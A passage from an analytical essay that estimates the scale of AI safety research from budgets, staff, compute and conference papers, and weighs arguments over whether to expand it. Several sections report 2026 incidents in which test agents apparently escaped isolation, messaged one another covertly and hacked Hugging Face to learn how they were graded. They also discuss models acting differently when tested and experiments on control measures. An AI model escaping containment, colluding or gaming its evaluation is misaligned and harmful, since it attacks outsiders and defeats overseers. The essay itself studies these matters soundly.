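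The staff tally can be used instead to estimate a rough total. About 900 of the people counted work outside the frontier developers and the British and American institutes. If each costs $200,000 a year in salary, office space and equipment, together they cost about $180 million. Adding the two government budgets would bring the annual total for the field outside the companies to about $280 million. The $200,000 is an assumption, and the true total could easily be half or twice as much.

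Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The $280 million is about 0.04 percent of that, but this is a poor measure of how AI research is divided between safety and other work. Most of the $725 billion pays for data centres, which run web search, online shops, other firms' software and chatbots for paying customers as well as AI research. The buildings and much of the equipment will last for years, whereas salaries must be paid every year. And the $280 million excludes the frontier developers' own spending on safety.

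A fairer comparison would use research budgets. Google DeepMind's costs are included in Alphabet's accounts and OpenAI has filed its share-sale documents confidentially, but Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) used the prospectus to estimate how the company divides its computing spending.

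| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on computing power for training, research and internal use. All safety research outside the companies costs $280 million, about 2.4 percent of that. That percentage is about sixty times the ratio based on data centres, but it isn't safety's share of AI research. The percentage leaves out the research budgets of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would lower it, and what all three companies spend on their own safety teams, which would raise it. Some of Anthropic's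 $12 billion also pays for staff to use Claude in their daily work, which isn't always research.

The amounts in the last row rose about fivefold in a year, so a steady effort could mean two very different levels of spending. To keep safety's share of that computing constant, Anthropic would have had to spend about five times as much on computing for safety in 2026 as in 2025. If it had spent the same number of dollars, safety's share would have fallen by about four fifths.

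### Papers

Publications are easier to count than budgets, and they can be counted by the same rule every year. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has made the broadest count. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the number of safety-related articles published between 2018 and 2023 at about 45,000, or about 2 percent of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312 percent over those years, but the share stayed small because AI research as a whole was growing too. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also found 2 percent for 2017 to 2022.

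There were too many articles to read, so ETO trained a model to sort them. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* says that analysts first labelled a sample by hand, following a written definition. The team then wrote simple rules to predict the label from keywords and other clues, and kept the rules whose labels were correct at least 74 percent of the time. They used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the result, checked it, and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database. The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies don't publish.

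ETO has since moved its data forward a year. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles overall. On these figures, safety makes up a little under 3 percent of AI research.

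The apparent rise from 2 to 3 percent may not be real, because both figures are rounded and ETO improved its database between the editions. American authors accounted for 30 percent of safety articles in the edition covering 2018 to 2023 and 21 percent in the next, although the two periods share five of their six years. Such a large shift probably comes from better records of where authors work. If the new database changed the American share that much, it could also have changed safety's share. Each edition also pools six years, so even a sharp recent rise would have only a small effect on the total.

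*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers a much narrower set of publications and gives yearly figures. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 from their titles and abstracts. The categories were safety, general capabilities, ethics and fairness, and a single category for truthfulness, reliability and explainability.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
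|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 and has nearly doubled again since. AI Impacts has drawn many of its survey respondents from these conferences, so respondents in 2022 and 2024 saw very different amounts of safety research around them, yet about the same proportion of each group wanted more.

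The conference analysis finds a higher share of safety research than ETO does, even though it excludes most work on bias and explainability and ETO includes it. This is because the two shares are calculated from different totals. ETO's two million articles cover every use of AI, from reading X-rays to predicting crop yields, and few of the researchers who wrote them have any reason to study safety. The conferences concentrate on the methods behind AI. Their papers are closer to what people have in mind when they compare safety with capability research, but they are a small and selective part of that work.

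The conference figures also leave out much safety research, which is published as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers are about AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, although some organisations work on little else. Safety's share could have risen partly because researchers who used to post their results online began to submit them to conferences.

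Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations in the staff tally. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to an established safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, leaving about 800 without. The analysis misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the conclusion much. If those 800 papers had five authors each and half of the names were repeats, about 2,000 people would have worked on safety without appearing in a count of safety organisations. That is twice the number of people in the tally outside the companies, but few of the 2,000 would have worked on safety full time.

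The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The author warns that a post on a company's front page and an entry in a list of papers are not comparable units. The author also suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company is announcing more about its products, while doing as much safety research as before.

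### Compute

There is hardly any data on how much computing power goes to safety research. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The outlet's breakdown has no line for safety. The best-known figure from any developer is the 20 percent of its computing power that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote to safety research. Neither the breakdown nor the promise shows how much computing power the companies actually use for safety.

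This gap matters more than the missing staff figures because computing power makes up so much of the cost of research. One percent of what Anthropic spent on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 was about $59 million. If each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found costs the company $1 million a year, a generous assumption, together they cost about $60 million over the same six months. Raising safety's share of the computing power by one percentage point would therefore cost about as much as doubling the safety staff. An outsider who knows only the headcount can't tell whether safety teams used 1 percent of the computing power and cost about $120 million in total for the half-year, or used 10 percent and cost over $650 million.

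A company that wanted to publish the share of its computing power used for safety research would first have to decide what to count. An experiment in which researchers train a model to deceive and then try to detect the deception clearly belongs. But training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, and tests before release cover both dangerous abilities and ordinary performance, sometimes in the same run. Two companies with identical research programmes could honestly report 2 percent and 15 percent, so a published share would mean little unless the company also explained what it had counted.

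Researchers outside the companies have far less money and computing power. Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The UK institute's annual budget would cover less than three days of that, and the American institute's about seven hours. Outside researchers don't need to spend as much as a developer, since testing a model costs much less than training one. But they can't repeat a full training run to see whether a safety method would have changed the result, so they have to rely on the developers for that evidence.

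### How the definition changes the share

Each of the 2,328 conference papers in the analysis is assigned to a single subdomain, so anyone can remove a subdomain and recalculate the share without counting a paper twice. This makes it possible to see how much the share depends on what counts as safety. Three of the subdomains are close to ordinary computer security and content moderation. Work on adversarial robustness (298 papers) protects models against inputs designed to fool them. Red-teaming (286) means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and safeguards (199) are filters and similar measures that stop a model from producing harmful material.

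| What counts as safety | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 subdomains | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 1,545 | 2.8% |
| Also without alignment training | 1,088 | 2.0% |
| Also without interpretability | 431 | 0.8% |

Each step can be defended. A researcher who worries mainly about losing control of very capable systems may leave out robustness and safeguards because companies need them to sell a reliable product and will pay for them anyway. She may leave out alignment training, the methods for making models behave as intended, for a similar reason. Interpretability is harder to place. The survey's organisers count it only when its purpose is safety, but the title and abstract, which are all the classifier has, may not make that purpose clear. The remaining 431 papers cover topics such as supervising systems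 that outperform their supervisors, testing for dangerous abilities and detecting deception.

Counting research on bias as safety research can also raise the total. ETO includes work on undesired bias, and its earlier edition listed gender bias and algorithmic fairness among the main clusters of safety research. The conference analysis puts such papers in a separate class. If there were 2,000 of them, a number chosen only for illustration, adding them to the full list would raise safety's share from 4.2 to 7.8 percent. A researcher concerned only with present harms might count these 2,000 papers together with those on robustness, red-teaming and safeguards and get 5 percent, without including any of the papers counted by the colleague who got 0.8 percent.

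ETO's definition also includes research on whether AI systems keep working when conditions differ from those in training, which matters greatly to makers of cars and industrial machinery. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data include Robert Bosch, the German car-parts and engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO leaves out most policy research, which the survey's organisers include.

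Staff counts depend just as much on what counts as safety work. Glass.ai's 373 people include those who keep the companies' systems secure and those who protect users, but the column doesn't give the size of either group. If the two groups together made up half of the total, leaving them out would lower the share of employees working on safety from 3.4 to 1.7 percent. Including the moderators whom technology companies often hire through contractors could raise the share well above 3.4 percent.

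Two researchers can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the present level of safety research. Suppose both think that 4 percent of conference papers should be about safety. One counts all 17 subdomains, finds 4.2 percent over the whole period, and answers "about the same". The other counts only the last 431 papers, gets 0.8 percent, and wants the field to grow fivefold. More accurate counts would not settle this, because the researchers disagree about which research reduces the risks they care about. The survey's definition allows both answers.

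## The arguments for expanding research and for holding it steady

Surveys have collected almost no reasons for researchers' answers, but computer scientists and philosophers have been publishing their own arguments for more than a decade. They disagree about when safety research becomes useful, whether ordinary engineering would make AI safe anyway, whether research on extreme risks takes away from work on present harms, which defences should be funded, and who will pay for them. Nobody knows how many survey respondents share the public arguments described below.

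### Too early or already late

Some sceptics think researchers can do little to make machines safe before anyone has built them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X in May 2024 that the field needs at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before it urgently works out how to control systems much smarter than people. If he is right, safety research done now rests on guesses about how those systems will work, and most of it will be useless when they arrive.

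In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, worked out when it makes sense to wait. He pointed out that the further off a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and how to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

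Ord also gave reasons to start early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. Training is useful for more years if people get it at the start of their careers. Recruitment compounds, and he suggested that one extra hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't put up the fourth floor of a tower before the third, so hiring many people in the last year won't make up for lost time. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

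He advised spending the decade after 2014 building up people, money and a better idea of where to go, and leaving most technical research until later. He made an exception for early technical work that would show whether the risk was credible or make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics. His advice depended on most of the risk being 25 to 35 years away. For this he cited a survey in which 174 experts gave a median of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, while a subgroup of leading researchers gave 2050.

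The same reasoning gives a different answer when the interval is shorter. Ord gives no yearly rate, but suppose research loses 7 percent of its value for each year it comes before the danger. Work done thirty years ahead keeps about 11 percent of its value (0.93³⁰), close to Ord's tenth, while work done five years ahead keeps about 70 percent (0.93⁵). Someone who accepts his argument should therefore want direct research now if they think very capable systems may be a few years away, but can use the argument to hold back if they still expect to wait decades. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can know when such systems will arrive and that people should plan a portfolio of work around that uncertainty. The portfolio would presumably include some research that is useful only if they arrive soon.

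Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, think the field is already behind schedule. The 25 authors, who include Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published the final version in *Science* in May 2024. They argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon, and that society took decades to confront climate change but may not have that long for AI.

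At least one early result has proved useful on later systems. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which behaviour they preferred. Developers later used the same method to train chatbots to follow instructions, which no chatbot had been built to do in 2017. One success doesn't show how much other early work was wasted. Researchers could check which of the safety techniques published ten, five and two years ago developers still use. If most of the oldest ones are no longer used, the case for waiting is stronger than this example suggests.

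### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes this and other cases, including agents that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). At the end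 of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Safety researchers now have real incidents to study, with records of agents that left their test environment, communicated when they weren't supposed to and attacked outsiders. They can use those records to check which precautions would have stopped the agents. By Ord's reasoning, direct research becomes more valuable at this point because people can see the problem up close and are less likely to work on the wrong one.

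In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Jan Brauner, one of Bengio's co-authors, urged people to prepare for risks that might seem like science fiction. The first he listed was AI systems hacking into essential networks and infrastructure. 26 months later, OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, Hugging Face. This fulfilled only part of the forecast, because Hugging Face is not essential infrastructure and OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test.

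None of this shows that a catastrophe is near. In 2016, most of the AI researchers Oren Etzioni polled expected superintelligence to be at least 25 years away. In September 2026, he still told the *New York Times* reporters Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, "We are very far away." He thought an escaped virus was clearly a greater worry than an AI that escapes and kills millions. The summer's attacks caused no known harm to ordinary people, so Etzioni can accept the facts about them and keep his view. But his claim is about how soon AI could kill millions of people, and research on controlling agents can be useful long before that.

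Some sceptics are willing to wait because they expect people to have many chances to stop a dangerous system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker said people could avoid the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer by not building one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine trying to exterminate them and turn it off, though he has since become more worried. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that machines would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated.

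Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system would foresee attempts to switch it off, and that the best chance to intervene therefore comes before anyone builds it. Developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. The Hugging Face attack is a modest test of whether people notice such dangers. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). People did notice the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents, but tracing it took a week even though the agents were poor at hiding their activity. Better tools for spotting such behaviour would make it safer to wait, and developing them is itself safety research.

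### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

LeCun thinks safety will come from building AI well, and in May 2024 he compared it to aviation. Nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make jet airliners safe, because the turbojet did not exist yet. People now cross oceans in twin-engined jets with very little risk because engineers spent decades carefully designing and refining them, with no special recipe for safety. LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way, as designers give systems objectives and fixed limits on how they may pursue them, test the systems, and correct the faults they find. Companies have good reason to do this, because few customers will keep paying for an assistant that deletes their files.

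Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Systems that follow instructions too literally would therefore fail early, while their failures still do little harm.

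Bengio and colleagues disagree that the problems will shrink as systems improve. They write that some kinds of robustness get better as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. A company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one with more computing power, but it can't solve most safety problems that way. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that ordinary testing can find the failures that matter most, since a test may reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out.

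Part of the difficulty is that testing cannot easily rule out rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs independently with probability *p* each time someone uses a system. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a company therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a product with a billion uses a day could fail hundreds of times a day. For most faults this is tolerable, because users complain and the company fixes the product. Airlines and aircraft makers learned from crashes in much the same way. This method doesn't work when a single failure could be catastrophic, because nobody can wait for the first one and then correct the design.

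Running more tests doesn't help if a system behaves differently when it recognises one, because the results show only how it behaves when tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave well during evaluation because they recognise the test. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and build further defences outside the model.

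Both sides can cite the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked another company to find out how they were being graded, which makes it less plausible that a test shows how an agent behaves when it isn't being tested. Many safety researchers therefore expect agents to become harder to control as they learn to reason covertly. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents hid their traces badly and were caught while still far from able to do serious harm, as one would expect if dangerous behaviour emerges gradually.

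Researchers could measure what ordinary engineering misses by planting hidden faults in models and giving the models to two teams. The first team would run the checks a company normally runs before selling a product, and the second would use specialised safety methods. If the first team found nearly all the faults, LeCun's confidence would be justified for failures of that kind. If it found only the obvious ones, the case for separate research would be much stronger.

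### One argument in premises

A broader version of the trust in ordinary measures holds that serious AI risks come from familiar human failings, and that society should work on those. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They pieced it together from remarks that AI experts made to the press, so no single critic necessarily accepts every step. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the steps can be checked without trusting anyone. In simplified form, they are:

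1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only where human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice, play a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
4. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If people can reduce the threat in this way and have good reasons to do so anyway, they have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over.
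6. Therefore, they have little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues question whether human failings always play a part in technological disasters. Separate teams might each act sensibly and publish results that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. A defender could answer that combining them without enough thought is also a human failing. But if every technological disaster counts as a human failing, the claim becomes trivial and no longer helps anyone decide which failings to work on.

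The weakest step is from "these measures would help" to "little else is needed". To justify it, a defender would have to show how much danger remains after people have become more careful, and that further research would do little to reduce it. The earlier steps don't establish how much remains. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may need to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, in which case the research is part of the remedy.

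Many security specialists blamed the summer's incidents on negligence at the AI companies, which fits the first premise. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they expect those methods to fall short as agents improve, unless people invest in better ones. An incident caused by negligence can therefore still be a reason for more research.

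### Present harms and future ones

Other critics object that research on extreme risks may displace work on present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, have argued that talk of existential risk draws attention from problems people already have, such as biased decisions, false information, fraud and the loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* added that fear of a future disaster fuels competition between countries and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this fear also lets companies look responsible without dealing with the harm they do now.

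The worry that attention to superintelligence will draw resources away from the harms of existing systems is reasonable, because legislators' time, research grants and newspaper space are all limited. A politician who spends a session on a bill about superintelligence has less time for one about automated hiring. If philanthropists pay doctoral students well to study how to control superhuman machines, some of those students might otherwise have studied how algorithms treat benefit claimants.

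Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that concern about existential risk has drawn attention away from AI's other harms. They rely partly on a December 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that as existential risk became more prominent, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. They also note that in September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

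This evidence counts against a large displacement but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Interest in AI rose enormously after ChatGPT appeared, so work on present harms could have grown and still received less support than it otherwise would have. The evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024, before the incidents of 2026 and the public alarm that followed.

More recent press coverage gives the critics some support. In a 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare coverage of the summer's hacks with coverage of an Anthropic researcher named Coxon, who resigned in September and warned of human extinction. They estimate that the resignation drew orders of magnitude more attention, and they think this shows that the media favour existential risk over better-grounded concerns. They don't give a count of articles, though, and press attention is a poor measure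 of research funding. In any case, only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future harms because the two often have similar causes and solutions, and their list of research priorities includes reducing bias. The argument has some merit, since a better way to explain why a model refused someone a loan might also help explain why it lied. But the overlap is incomplete. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, concede that someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider ineffective. Research on jobs and wages overlaps even less, because economists do much of it and they need employment records more than access to a model's internals.

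To settle the question, researchers would need to track funding and careers over time. They could check whether funders who began to support work on extreme risks cut their grants for work on present harms, and whether the scientists those funders hired had left work on present harms. A yearly count of ethics and fairness papers at the main machine-learning conferences would show whether such work was shrinking, but not why.

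People on both sides of this dispute can hold the expand position, because the survey counts research on either kind of harm.

### Which defences to fund

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the people most afraid of AI that society spends far too little on preventing disasters. The main example in their newsletter essay is pandemics. In 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is worse because the field has no tradition of modelling catastrophic failures. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, doesn't cover severe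 cyberattacks backed by states.

Yet they think that existential risk from AI is the wrong reason to act and that work shouldn't start with alignment. In their view, AI amplifies weaknesses society already has, so the main remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

Knight Columbia's essay argues that alignment offers limited protection against misuse because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone planning to steal passwords might ask one model to summarise an employee's public posts and another to write a persuasive email. Both requests look like ordinary office work, and only the attacker knows how they fit together. Refusing every persuasive email would make a model useless for marketing, and knowing enough about each user to judge his intentions would require it to hold a dangerous amount of personal data. The essay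 favours putting most of the defence elsewhere, in measures that also work when the attacker uses no AI. These include email filters, browser warnings and staff training against phishing, and checks on orders for biological materials against engineered diseases.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, where a system pursues a goal its makers never intended and causes a disaster, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They put it in the same category as the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, and no amount of observation would remove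 the uncertainty.

A supporter of expansion can fairly reply that astronomers reacted to the asteroid by studying it more closely. If research can show whether a possible catastrophe is real, the uncertainty is a reason to fund the research, even if it is too early to pay for expensive defences. Narayanan seems to accept this at least in part. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them.

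The incidents of 2026 led the two authors to revise some of their views. In September they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want investment in new methods for controlling capable agents, practical tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies to make sure people use them. They also think an extra dollar would do more good in control than in alignment. Very few of the safety papers at the main conferences deal with control, so it has plenty of room to grow.

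This view is hard to place on the survey's scale. Narayanan and Kapoor think the present effort is badly inadequate, so they don't favour holding it steady. But much of what they would fund, such as email filters and pandemic preparation, isn't AI research and falls outside the survey's question. Within AI safety research, they want more work on control and see less to gain from extra work on alignment, which many supporters of expansion consider the central problem. They might well choose "more" if asked, but that wouldn't mean they wanted every existing programme doubled.

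The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts rapid progress towards superintelligence, disagrees with them on both points. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that control without alignment is enough, and rejects treating some risks as a separate "speculative" class that deserves low priority. If a system becomes capable enough to defeat every outside restraint, its goals matter a great deal.

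Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts alignment for a different reason. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, who could then easily create dangerous technologies. An obedient system doesn't remove that danger, because it may obey someone who wants a weapon. Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, so he can take the risk of extinction seriously and still not want more of what is usually called safety research.

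Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Researchers can place capable models under control measures, have them try to escape, and repeat the test with each new generation. If the measures keep working as the models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case for spending additional money on control. If only well-aligned models stay within bounds, the AI Futures Project has a strong case for spending it on alignment. For misuse, funders could compare whether a given sum prevents more attacks when spent on screening and filters or on training models to refuse.

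But governments might not choose the option that works best. In AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that resilience depends on getting better at ordinary policymaking, which the American federal government does slowly. Restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes throughout society, even where those broader changes would protect people better.

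### Who will pay

Much safety knowledge is what economists call a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a study costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the company and its customers would have suffered only 5 percent of that harm, the study saves the company at most $5 million, so the company has no commercial reason to fund it. If the company publishes the results, rivals can use them for free. Competition further discourages safety research, because a company that moves people and computing power to it may fall behind one that doesn't. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites several models in which developers racing to build AI neglect safety.

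*We have no Science of safe AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that safe AI is an unsolved scientific problem that industry is unlikely to prioritize and has shown little sign of prioritizing. It therefore calls on policymakers to take the lead.

Those who would hold research steady reply that companies already pay for much of it because they need their products to work. Banks don't want chatbots that invent account balances, and software companies don't want assistants that insult users. Narayanan and Kapoor note that alignment training has reduced harmful and biased output and was essential to selling language models. Government funding for the same work might only replace money the companies would have spent. Companies also have reasons to share their results, since publishing helps them recruit scientists and an accident at one company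 can lead to regulation of all of them.

Experience in other industries suggests that each argument is right in some circumstances. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a car's brakes fail, people can usually trace the crash to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about whether social media recommendation systems have harmed teenagers or public debate, and the companies can carry on. Even with cars, people took a long time to expect manufacturers to be responsible for safety. They think some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media.

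By this reasoning, companies will tend to pay for research on failures that customers notice and can trace to the company. They have much less reason to pay for research on harm to people who aren't their customers, on damage that builds up slowly, or on disasters so large that no company could cover the losses. OpenAI was testing the summer's agents, which had no customers, so the need for a reliable product gave it little reason to restrain them. The harm fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

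Liability could change this by making companies pay for damage to outsiders. Bengio and colleagues want the law to hold frontier developers responsible for harm they could reasonably foresee and prevent, and Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do. People who disagree about existential risk can therefore agree on liability. But it would be weakest against extinction, the risk that most worries Bengio and colleagues, because no court could collect damages afterward.

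Frontier developers don't publish what they spend on safety work that doesn't improve a product, or whether they maintain that spending when money or computing power is short. Outsiders would need both pieces of information to judge how much safety research companies would do without public money.

### A third of the budget

In response to the underfunding of safety research, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Besides alignment, the proposal covers research on honesty, robustness, interpretability, bias, tests for dangerous abilities, risk assessment and defences against misuse.

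Researchers who favor expanding AI safety research argue that the stakes are very high, that more computing power won't solve safety problems by itself, and that the present effort is small. They cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They argue that more work may bring progress because researchers have done comparatively little on many of the problems, but they admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time.

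The proposal to spend one third on safety does not include a calculation of that figure. Its only justification is that the amount would be comparable to spending on AI capabilities. If all the rest went to capabilities research, safety would still receive only half as much, so "comparable" must mean roughly similar in size. The same argument would support a quarter or a half equally well. The figure makes more sense as a call for safety to be one of the field's main activities than as an estimate of the point where further spending stops being worthwhile. Economists have tried to estimate that point with formal models.

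Anthropic spends roughly $12 billion a year on computing for training, research and internal use. A third of that is $4 billion, about fourteen times the rough estimate of spending on all safety research outside the companies. The actual increase would be smaller, because not all of that computing is for research and some already goes to safety, but it would probably still be too large for the existing field to absorb quickly.

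In 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research, spread over four years. That share was less than a third, and the same amount of computing power would now be a much smaller share of OpenAI's total because the company has kept acquiring more. In 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a minimum share of computing power for safety research and a requirement that the research be transparent.

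Outsiders can't tell whether any frontier developer meets the one-third target, because the companies don't publish their safety spending and the answer would depend on what they counted as safety. If the target were compulsory, disagreements about what counts would become legal disputes. According to Gan, regulators could measure how much computing power a company uses, and cloud providers can see whether it is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

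## Economic models of how much to spend

To calculate how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, economists need to know how likely the danger is, how much money avoiding it is worth, and how much each additional dollar lowers the risk. They have a standard method for valuing avoided deaths, but they mostly have to guess the likelihood and the effect of spending.

### What a small risk is worth

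Governments already use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value is the sum people are willing to pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, 100,000 people each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million and on average save one life. American agencies use roughly that figure. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, so by this standard they are well worth their cost.

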